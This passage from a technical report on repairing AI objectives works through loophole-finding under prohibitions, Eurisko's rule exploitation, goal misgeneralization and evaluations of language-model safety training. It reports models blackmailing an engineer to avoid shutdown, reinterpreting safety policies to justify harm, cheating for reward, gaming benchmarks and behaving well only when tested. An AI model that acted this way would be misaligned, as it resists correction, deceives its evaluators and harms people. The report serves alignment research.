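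The article recommends letting a system use only approved kinds of plans, because a list of forbidden ones will always be incomplete. An arm restricted to approved routes couldn't skim the laptop's edge unless someone had approved that route, but it also couldn't work around a rearranged table until someone approved new routes.

### Why the next-best plan is often close

A robot attempts a bad behavior because the behavior scores highly, so there are likely to be other high-scoring behaviors close to it. Stuart Armstrong gives this intuition in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*.

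A simple bound makes this precise. Let $d(x, y)$ be the distance between two plans, and suppose the objective changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance:

$$|R(x) - R(y)| \leq K\, d(x, y).$$

If some allowed plan $X'$ lies within distance $e$ of the forbidden plan $X$, then

$$R(X') \geq R(X) - Ke.$$

The best allowed plan scores at least as well as $X'$, so the prohibition lowers the robot's best score by at most $Ke$. With $K = 2$ and $e = 0.1$, the reduction is at most 0.2.

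The bound limits the loss, but the best allowed plan could still be completely different from $X$ and score almost as well. It must be close to $X$ only if every distant plan scores more than 0.2 lower. The bound does rule out the plan the person wanted as the best allowed plan if it scores more than 0.2 below $X$ under the robot's objective.

In an invented version of the laptop task, each plan shifts the arm's path sideways by some distance and loses 2 points per meter. The straight path crosses the laptop 0.1 meters inside its edge. Once the person forbids crossing the laptop, the arm shifts by 0.1 meters, the least the rule allows, and loses 0.2 points. The person wanted the cup to stay 0.3 meters clear of the laptop, which would take a shift of 0.4 meters and lose 0.8 points. If they then forbid coming within 0.05 meters of the laptop, the arm again shifts by only the required distance,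 now 0.15 meters.

By the same inequality, if the plan the person wants scores $m$ points below $X$, the prohibition must cover every plan within $m/K$ of $X$, which here is 0.8/2, or 0.4 meters. If any plan in that range is still allowed, the robot will prefer it to the one the person wants.

The argument fails in at least three situations. First, the robot may have few options, as in the two-scene example, where forbidding the straight route leaves only a detour that looks nothing like it. Second, the objective may change sharply between similar plans. With $K = 50$, the argument guarantees only that the loss is at most 5, which is almost uninformative, and a plug that stops just short of its socket earns none of the reward for plugging it in. Third, the prohibition may cover the whole relevant class of plans, which makes $e$ large.

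The distance between two plans also depends on how it is measured. Paying someone to administer heroin is very different from having a machine do it if the measure is who acts, but nearly the same if the measure is what happens in the patient's brain, which is what the happiness objective scores. The programmers kept forbidding particular means while the AI ranked plans by results, so there was always an allowed plan with a result close to that of the forbidden one.

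### An intact objective or a wrongly updated one

A robot that gets around a prohibition can look just like one that learned a wrong objective from a correction. The first robot still has its old objective, and its planner is still searching for ways to satisfy it. The second robot's objective did change, but to a wrong one that is consistent with the correction.

Suppose a person has corrected two robots in scene A, where the laptop is on the right. The patched robot keeps its original weights of 0 for the laptop and 0 for the right half of the table, and it stores the prohibition "never over a laptop on the right half." The updated robot has no prohibition and has learned a weight of −0.5 for both. As before, each extra unit of path carries a penalty of 0.2.

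| Test | Patched robot | Updated robot | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A, laptop on the right | Goes around | Goes around | Go around |
| Scene B, laptop on the left | Crosses laptop | Crosses laptop | Go around |
| Scene A without the laptop | Goes straight | Detours to the left | Go straight |
| Scene A with any prohibition switched off | Crosses laptop | Goes around | Go around |

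Both faults appear in Scene B, but the empty table is needed to tell them apart. There, the updated robot scores the straight route at −0.5 and the detour at −0.2, so it avoids half of a table with nothing on it. The patched robot behaves as it would have without the correction, because its prohibition doesn't apply and its objective hasn't changed.

This test isn't perfect, because some updated robots also go straight across the empty table. For example, a robot with weights of −0.15 and −0.1 goes around the laptop in scene A, crosses it in scene B and takes the straight route when there is no laptop. If both weights lie between −1 and 0 and all pairs are equally likely, about 6% of the updated robots that fail in scene B would be mistaken for patched ones. Switching off the prohibition settles whether a robot is patched, but requires access to its software. Another sign is that a patched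 robot's path tends to follow the prohibition's boundary and move when the boundary moves.

The diagnosis matters because the two robots need different remedies. A correction in scene B would repair the updated robot's weights, but it would only add another item to the patched robot's list.

### Whether anyone would build such a system

In the comments on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it described a problem people would face. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system to maximize some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that "looks totally doomed." He read the argument as a reason to reject the whole approach of giving an AI an explicit, directly defined goal. He wrote that a design with this problem is likely to be unworkable for many other reasons too, and he expected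 reasonable people to work on better designs, or at least ones with subtler flaws. He wasn't sure that he disagreed with the article.

Someone editing the article replied and tried to locate a disagreement over whether advanced agents will choose plans by their consequences, or maximize anything at all over a rich space of options. The editor thought they would, and took Christiano to be counting on "approval agents," which choose the actions an overseer would rate most highly. The editor expected that such agents would turn out to maximize something over a rich space once somebody worked out their design in detail. The editor also promised to make clear in the article that the problem arises from this kind of maximizing where nobody can specify values precisely.

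Christiano's point is a strong argument against trying to make an AI safe by patching it indefinitely. It is weaker for robot arms, where maximizing a reward subject to constraints is ordinary engineering. If a constraint learned with Scobee and Sastry's method is slightly too narrow, the robot can still choose something similar to what the person ruled out. This is less of a problem for these robots because their tasks are small and their designers can choose features that cover most of what matters.

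### Learning the rule behind the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that hurries through its work and breaks a white vase. Its owner adds a patch, the rule "don't break any white vases." The robot then breaks a blue one, and the list of patches grows to include red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggests that the robot treat the patches as examples and infer the general behavior they are meant to prevent, which is breaking vases. He notes that even the first patch takes some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place and any light.

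The more ambitious version would start from varied patches, such as not vacuuming the cat, not using bleach on paintings and not obeying orders from drunk people. From these, the robot would infer a very different restriction, such as not imprisoning small children. Armstrong left open whether any set of examples could be rich enough for this, and whether the robot might learn to manipulate people instead.

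One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple, smooth functions. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors, so a network should be more likely to learn it. A smooth function would also give similar penalties to similar actions, which would make plans close to a forbidden one look risky.

The bound from earlier shows why a smooth penalty could help. Suppose the robot learns a penalty of 1 for the forbidden plan $X$, and this penalty, like the objective, changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. A plan 0.1 away from $X$ then still has a penalty of at least 0.8, so it scores at least 0.8 below what $X$ originally scored. If the person's preferred plan has no penalty and scores only 0.5 below $X$'s original score, the robot will choose that plan over the near copy. The penalty from a hand-written patch drops to zero at the patch's boundary, so a similar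 plan just outside it gets no penalty. But a smooth penalty also discourages harmless plans close to $X$.

Another commenter replied that the preference for simplicity helps only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience will often be that reward comes from button presses. A robot that learned this rule would have reason to get the button pressed by any means.

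A third objection was that nobody would write such narrow patches for a system with a complex model of what people want. If a grandfather yells at a child for breaking a white vase while sweeping the shop, the child doesn't conclude that breaking blue vases is allowed. The grandfather might also show the child a safer way to sweep. The reply was that the patches were illustrations and weren't meant to be realistic. That is fair, but the objection does show that the proposal needs a robot that already has the concept of a vase, or of things people don't want broken.

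Armstrong's idea also brings back the ambiguity of corrections, since the vase patches fit "don't break anything ceramic" as well as "don't break vases." Armstrong later commented on the page that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he did not say which parts.

### Eurisko and the naval game

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes how Eurisko, a program Lenat built at Stanford University, designed fleets for a tournament of a futuristic naval war game. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on up to 100 ships, with about 50 design choices per ship. Eurisko created fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

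Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament, partly by exploiting the rules. Players had to keep some of their tonnage out of battle, in ships that served as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships as tenders and swapped them in when ships at the front took moderate damage. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had only done it in desperation, near the end of a stalemate. The fleet also had a tiny, agile ship that no reasonable enemy could hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start again.

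The organizers patched the rules by making trading places slower, prohibiting repairs and outlawing the unhittable ship. Lenat reports that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

Housman's (1982) draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, shows how the organizers proposed to patch the rules. It notes that many players were trying to use robot pilots to get around the limit on pilots, and suggests a more specific rule against robots. Others were buying large batteries of weapons just to exploit a rule about how batteries absorb damage. So human players were also searching the rules for gaps. Arbital claims that people often respond to a new law with something that barely complies with it, but the article cites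 no particular case, so Housman's draft is better evidence for the claim. One of the draft's new tactical rules would have let attackers slip behind the enemy's reserve ships, and a reviewer immediately worried that players would hide huge warships between two small fighters.

Eurisko met the three preconditions. It searched for fleets that won, the space of legal fleets was immense, and the organizers could not say exactly what a reasonable fleet was. The case also isolates the effect of leaving the objective unchanged, because Eurisko's objective in both years was to win and only the rules changed.

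Eurisko's fleets give mixed support to the idea that the next plan will be *similar*. Having a damaged ship sink itself did roughly the same job as having ships trade places, since both kept damaged ships from holding back the fleet. But *EURISKO*, a companion paper by Lenat, explains that most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armored, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armor. After the organizers banned a tiny ship with no weapons, a ship with massive weapons and almost no defense took on a key role. Both fleets lacked large guns, and Eurisko reused a general rule it had learned in 1981, to choose designs that were nearly but not quite extreme. Its method of finding loopholes carried over better than the loopholes themselves, and the best allowed fleet was very different from the 1981 fleet and scored well for different reasons.

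Eurisko also had a lot of human help. Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours of running time, removing rules he considered bad and rewarding those he liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win. He saw nothing wrong with using loopholes, since his goal was to win the tournament. He also expected to find them, because any 100-page model of the real world is bound to be incomplete.

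According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account (Johnson, 1984), Lenat said the organizers had announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too little time for Eurisko to design a fleet from scratch. After the second win, the organizers asked Lenat not to compete again, saying they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

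## Repairs to trained policies that contain no written reward

Lenat knew Eurisko's objective because he had chosen it. Many current robots run on a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands, and language models are networks that turn text into more text. Such a network may have learned by copying people, by earning reward or both, but after training it is only a very large set of numbers. None of those numbers is a laptop weight that an engineer could read or that a person could lower by pushing the robot.

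### Inferring an objective from a policy

When a system contains no written reward, it is less clear what it means to correct its behavior but not its objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) help clarify this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by distinguishing the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioral objective, which is the reward the trained system appears to maximize in a new environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended objective. For example, an arm that carries a cup smoothly over a laptop in a new room has kept its skills but has the wrong goal, whereas an arm that drops the cup has lost a skill.

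An observer infers the behavioral objective from a trajectory $\tau$ in the same way that a robot infers a person's reward:

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\, P(R).$$

The ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning therefore applies here too, except that people are now uncertain about the robot's objective. Every behavior is consistent with some reward, so Langosco and colleagues also require that the system's trajectories in the new environment be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is a device running a policy that nothing has optimized. Otherwise, there is little point in talking about its objective.

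On this definition, "the objective is still wrong" is a prediction about held-out cases. Suppose a policy network goes around the laptop in scene A after a correction. Someone who says it has instead learned to avoid the right half of the table is predicting that it will cross the laptop in scene B and still take a detour when the table is empty. If it does neither, the claim is false, whatever the network's weights are.

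A network may also have no single objective. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. In one game, the actor learned to move in a certain direction, while the critic learned to value a certain place. Only the actor controls the agent, but someone looking inside the network for its goal could find two. A larger network might similarly behave as if it had one objective in some situations and a different one in others. Training could then repair the behavior in one kind of situation and leave the rest unchanged, even though there was no single underlying objective that training had failed to correct.

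### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

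The training levels here correspond to the displayed cases, and the coin and the end of the level are confounded features. The layouts varied greatly because a program generated a new one for each level, but this variety could not separate the coin from the end of the level. The agents might also have learned to run toward the wall rather than to the right, so Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to distinguish the two and found that the actor had learned to move right.

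They then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. A few well-chosen cases can therefore correct a failure that persists after a huge number of confounded ones, as one push in scene B did for the arm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

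It is hard to predict how much variety is enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere but kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

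Success rates can also hide the problem. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin positions were random, it mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its way and ran past the others. It still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, which could be mistaken for evidence that it usually went for the coin. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference may be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

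Sometimes training doesn't settle which behavior would count as a failure. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and nothing in the training levels distinguished the two.

### Robot corrections that stay local on purpose

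A robot's designers may not want a correction to spread. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses near misses, such as a gripper that closes slightly to one side of an object. The policy turns random noise into a sequence of arm poses in several small steps, each with a velocity that the network computes. A person who sees the arm going wrong holds down a button on a virtual-reality controller and moves the controller to shift the arm. The method then leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, to change the velocities so that the same noise leads to the corrected poses.

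Even a small add-on can change what the arm does everywhere, so a second small network, called a gate, learns to recognize the situations in which the person made corrections. The robot uses the velocity

$$f(x, c) + \alpha(c)\, v(x, c),$$

where $x$ is the partly formed action, $c$ is what the robot observes, $f$ is the original velocity, $v$ is the change from the add-on, and $\alpha$ is the output of the gate, rounded to 0 or 1. When $\alpha$ is 0, the arm does exactly what it would have done before the correction. In this report's terms, FlowCorrect is a patch with a learned boundary.

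Welte and colleagues tested it on a real arm with four tasks: placing a cube, pouring from a cup, turning a cup upright, and inserting a part into a tool. The original policy for each task had learned from eight demonstrations. For each task, they chose four starting conditions in which the policy usually failed. Three were inside the area covered by the demonstrations, and the fourth was a position outside that area or, for pouring, a smaller cup. They recorded ten corrected runs for each condition and five successful runs that needed no correction. They also measured success on a grid of 30 positions across the demonstrated area.

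| Policy | 30 grid positions | Corrected cases inside the area | Corrected cases outside the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FlowCorrect | 65.0% | 85.8% | 77.5% |
| FlowCorrect without the gate | 54.2% | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Whole network retrained on all the new runs | 57.5% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Whole network retrained on corrected runs only | 36.7% | 90.8% | 87.5% |

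In the last row, retraining the network on corrected runs made the arm perform worse across the grid than it did with no correction. The retrained network still outperformed FlowCorrect on the corrected cases, so testing only those cases can be misleading.

The gate limited such damage, and FlowCorrect's corrections also seem to have helped at nearby positions. The three corrected positions lie within the area the grid covers. If all three were among the grid's 30 positions, they would account for about 8 of the 15 percentage points FlowCorrect gained, and the other 7 or so would have come from positions nobody had corrected.

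The corrections sometimes failed even in the situations where people had given them. With the smaller cup, success at pouring rose only from 0 to 2 out of 10, while retraining the whole network raised it to 10 out of 10. In the cube task, success at one position reached only 3 out of 10 because a nearby corrected position needed a shift in a different direction, and the add-on overcorrected toward that position. Welte and colleagues suggest that a future version could keep "a small memory of localized patches." This might stop corrections from interfering with one another, but it would also lengthen the list of special cases.

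*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further in keeping corrections local. Its robot learns from both a task reward and people's interventions, and a gate sets how strongly the interventions shape the robot's policy in each state. Training pushes the gate's output toward zero in states where the robot was acting without intervention, to keep people's preferences from spreading to situations where they might not apply. The gate can also prevent good generalization. If people correct an arm only when the laptop is on the right, the gate's output may stay near zero when the laptop is on the left, even if the same correction is needed there.

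### Using a correction without copying it

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, also leave the original policy unchanged, but their robot doesn't treat the person's correction as the action it should learn. The method, Adaptive Residual Correction or ARC, adds a small adjustment to the policy's action $a^B$:

$$a = a^B + g\,Bz.$$

Here $g$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1, the columns of $B$ are a few directions of joint movement, and $z$ sets how far the arm moves along each. The robot learns the gate and the directions from 8 to 10 runs per task in which a person made occasional corrections. It then practices alone, using reinforcement learning to find the values of $z$ that lead to success.

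The researchers trained the gate on the five time steps just before each correction. They also trained one on the steps during corrections. In ten runs without a person, the gate trained on the earlier steps switched on every time, while the other never did. During a correction, the arm is in states it would not have reached alone, so data from those moments is a poor guide to when the robot needs help.

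The arm had seven joints, but in each task two or three directions of movement accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. The researchers compared ARC with the original policy and with a version that copied the person's corrections, running 12 trials per task on a real humanoid robot.

| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
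| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total out of 36 | 12 | 11 | 27 |

Copying the corrections did no better overall than ignoring them. A person chooses a correction to rescue the arm from its current state, and the same movement in a slightly different state can knock over the cup. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the copying version could adjust all seven joints freely while ARC's movements were restricted. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another copying version with ARC's restrictions, and it still made much larger adjustments than ARC, with a median of 0.52 degrees against 0.14. But they don't report success rates for that version.

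ARC depends on a task reward that captures what the person wanted. This is reasonable for stacking trays, where the person intervenes because the trays are about to miss each other. It would be a poor assumption for the laptop, where someone who pushes the arm off its path objects to something that a reward for reaching the goal leaves out. ARC would learn when they tend to push and in which directions, then search those directions for whatever reaches the goal most reliably. Although the policy contains no written reward, designers use one to train the repair, so any gap in that reward carries over to the repair.

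### A correction that carried over to new scenes

The strongest counter-evidence from robots comes from Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*. They use a vision-language-action model, a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A person takes over when the robot is about to fail, shows a better motion and describes the problem in words, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate." A second model, which processes images and text, then writes a short program that computes a cost:

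$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\left(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}}\right).$$

$C_{\text{gate}}$ is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{correction}}$ measures the problem, such as how far the mug tilts. $C_{\text{task}}$ keeps the robot working on its task, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The program computes these terms from the positions of named objects in the scene.

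The robot finds those objects again in a new scene and calculates the cost there. If the cost passes a threshold, the robot generates several possible next movements, predicts where each would leave the objects, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The vision-language-action model never changes.

In Bahety and colleagues' simulated task with a mug and a coffee machine, the robot succeeded in 84% of 25 held-out cases after 8 corrections. A baseline that fine-tuned the network on people's corrective actions reached 28%. The paper is inconsistent about how many corrections the baseline received, giving the same number in one place and three times as many in another, but the baseline did much worse either way. Across three simulated tasks, fine-tuning helped when the robot started from the state in which people had corrected it, but not when the researchers moved the objects or changed the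 scene.

A real robot arm given 3 to 6 corrections per task completed 61.0% of task stages on average, compared with 35.1% with the next-best method. When objects were in new positions in a familiar scene, however, the improvement over the uncorrected policy was not statistically significant.

In another test, a person corrected the robot once, to keep it from hitting the steam handle of the coffee machine. The researchers then steered the robot toward the handle by remote control in 10 new scenes. In all 10, the learned cost detected the danger and the robot avoided the collision, so one correction can prevent the same failure in scenes the person never saw.

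The test covers one type of failure, which the person had named. Because the researchers steered the arm toward the handle, the test doesn't show how often the robot would have gone there on its own, or whether the cost would interfere when there was no danger. Ten successes are too few to show that the method is reliable, since a robot that failed in a quarter of such scenes would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

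The correction carried over because the method gave the robot a small written objective that refers to the handle, wherever the handle is. This resembles adding the right feature to a reward more than changing what the network has learned. If someone switched off that objective, the network would presumably steer into the handle as before.

The cost can also be wrong. Before accepting a cost, the method checks that it was higher just before the person stepped in than during the correction, and that it would have triggered before the person intervened. In scene A, a cost for being over the right half of the table would pass both checks. The person's words should rule it out. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that the program captures what the person meant.

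### Safety training that stays close to its examples

Developers of language models similarly find bad behavior in a test, train the model on examples of better behavior, and test it again. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models as agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes took seriously unethical actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

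In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) largely attribute this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. Such training had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for agents. One piece of evidence is that adding descriptions of tools to the existing chat-based training substantially reduced the bad behavior, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

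One repair is to train on scenarios like the ones in the test. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. The rate of misaligned actions in the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

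Training on scenarios like those in the original test nearly eliminated misaligned behavior on that test but did not reduce it in held-out automated audits, which look for many kinds of bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. They give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios before releasing it. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

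The same work contains evidence that repairs can carry over. In another set of examples, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant only gave advice in an ordinary chat. Training on these examples improved results on the agent test just as much with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the automated audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the examples were prepared without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behavior, the misalignment rate was 19%.

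A repair can therefore carry over between chat and agent settings, but this seems to depend on whether the examples convey a reason that applies in both. The evidence comes from a company studying its own models, often using other models as judges, and nobody can inspect the network to confirm that it has learned the reason.

Another of their findings fits the view that a network may not have a single objective. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model then relied less on its safety training and more on how AIs behave in stories in its training data. *training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a more extreme case, in which a model was deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model took harmful actions in pursuit of reward but stayed aligned in tests without a clear grader.

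### One set of examples, two different lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how examples can leave a language model's values undetermined. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by attachment to America. They then trained both copies on examples of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. The preferences fit a general taste for affordable things, a fondness for American things, or no wider value at all.

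The two models were trained on identical examples but generalized from them differently. The first preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, fashion and transportation. The second favored pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Someone who asked them only about cheese would probably have thought they were the same. The documents steered each model toward one of several explanations that fit the examples, as a person's spoken reason does for a robot.

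Li and colleagues then used the method on the kind of agent test that Claude 4 had failed. They trained models first on documents explaining how an AI should think about its own replacement, and then on short conversations that showed good behavior.

| Model | No added training | Conversations with written-out reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
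| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The numbers are average rates of misaligned actions. The documents' advantage can shrink with more data. On Qwen3-32B, large numbers of conversations with written-out reasoning worked about as well without the documents.

The researchers also compared documents that only stated rules with documents that explained them. After learning bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions, which resembles the nearest unblocked strategy. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

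OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results with a related approach. Training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs affected a model's behavior in tests that closely resembled the documents. But in chat tests, models trained on either kind scored about equally well, and both did better than a model trained on neither. In agent tests, the three models did not detectably differ. The methods differ, and Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the two together. Still, explaining the intended values in documents is not a dependable repair by itself.

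### Repairs tested on hidden benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested repairs on held-out cases more thoroughly than most. They had AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, search for training methods that would fix ten problems in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The agents tried a method for about 30 minutes, saw how the model scored on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark $b$ was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

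$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method couldn't score well by fixing a problem in only one kind of test.

For each problem, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The researchers then picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it in automated audits with conversations of one, three and five turns. These audits are a stricter test than the hidden benchmark because nobody had used them to choose a method. The repaired models did better than the originals in almost all the audits. The improvement on the hidden benchmarks also held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to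 4.7 times as large.

The variety of tests the agents could see mattered, because the result did not generalize when they optimized a single benchmark. Even good scores on several benchmarks could be misleading. In one extra run on sycophancy, the researchers required the agents to propose more novel methods. The winning method did at least as well as the ordinary one on the visible benchmarks, but worse in the audits.

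Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. But here Sonnet 5 was optimizing the audit score, so the audit was no longer a held-out test.

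A model that recognizes tests could learn to behave well only in them, which would improve its score without changing its behavior elsewhere. The researchers therefore rejected any method that made a model more likely to notice a test, both in this experiment and in their experiments with larger models. This precaution doesn't remove whatever ability to recognize tests a model had at the start.

These results are the best evidence for the view that training can repair more than the cases it covers, but they concern problems that people had already identified well enough to write benchmarks for. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that a new or rare failure has no benchmark for an agent to improve on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing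 work with errors that neither people nor AI agents detect, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is aligned.

New failures keep appearing. A year after the first tests of agents in fictional dilemmas, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The scenarios were new, so these results don't show that earlier repairs failed in the cases they were meant for. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one researcher writes that two Claude models seemed much less aligned in everyday use than Anthropic's published assessments had led him to expect. Anthropic acknowledges, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviors before release remains difficult.

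## How to tell whether the reward is fixed: distance measures and rollouts

Policy networks contain no written reward, so researchers had to judge repairs to them by how the systems behaved. When a robot has a written reward, a tester can also compare that reward directly with what the person wants. A robot can pass either kind of test and still have the wrong objective.

### Rollouts and their two errors

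A rollout is a run of the robot's policy that someone watches to judge its behavior. Researchers commonly test a learned reward by training a policy to maximize it, running that policy and scoring the runs under the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this method can lead researchers to accept a wrong reward or reject a correct one.

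A robot with a wrong reward can still behave correctly in tests. In a household version of their example, a person wants a cup on the shelf, with the table as second choice and the floor as last. The robot has also learned to prefer the shelf, but it ranks the floor above the table. It puts the cup on the shelf in every test, and its mistake appears only when the shelf is full and it puts the cup on the floor.

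A good reward can also produce poor rollouts, because the robot may train badly on it. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting a set of bouncing balls. Policies trained on the true reward earned an average of 9.6. Those trained on a reward learned from comparisons earned 10.8, and those trained on a shaped version of the true reward, which has the same best policies but is easier to learn from, earned 12.0. Judging by rollouts alone would have ranked the true reward last of these three.

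Comparing the scores of a failing policy and a good one under the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did, helps to tell an error in the reward from an error in training. In their tasks the failing policy scored higher, so the reward was at fault. A lower score would have meant that training had failed to find a policy with a higher learned reward.

A maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues comes closest to the situation of a corrected robot. They used two versions of a method that trains a policy and a reward together. The resulting policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 under the true reward, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward itself (−5.2). When the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the two learned rewards, those policies scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were badly wrong, and nobody could have discovered this by watching the original policies.

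Rollouts in new places are stronger evidence than rollouts where the robot learned. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) compares a robot's path in an unseen simulated environment with a path a person demonstrated there. It uses the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a point on either path and the nearest point on the other. The paths matched closely, which is evidence that the robot behaves as intended in such environments, but many different rewards could have produced the same path.

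### How many clean runs are enough

If a robot fails in a share $p$ of cases, it passes $n$ independent cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the usual rule of thumb:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Thirty clean runs therefore still allow a failure rate of up to about 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300. If one of the 30 runs fails, the limit rises to about 15%.

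For one or two runs, $3/n$ exceeds 100%, so the tester has to use the exact formula. Someone who declares the robot fixed after pushing the arm once and watching one clean run has ruled out only failure rates above 95%.

The limit applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. In the two-scene example, thirty clean runs in scene A, where the laptop is on the right, provide no evidence about scene B, where it is on the left. A random sample helps, but it can miss rare cases. If the laptop is on the left in 5% of all scenes, a random sample of thirty will include no such scene about 21% of the time.

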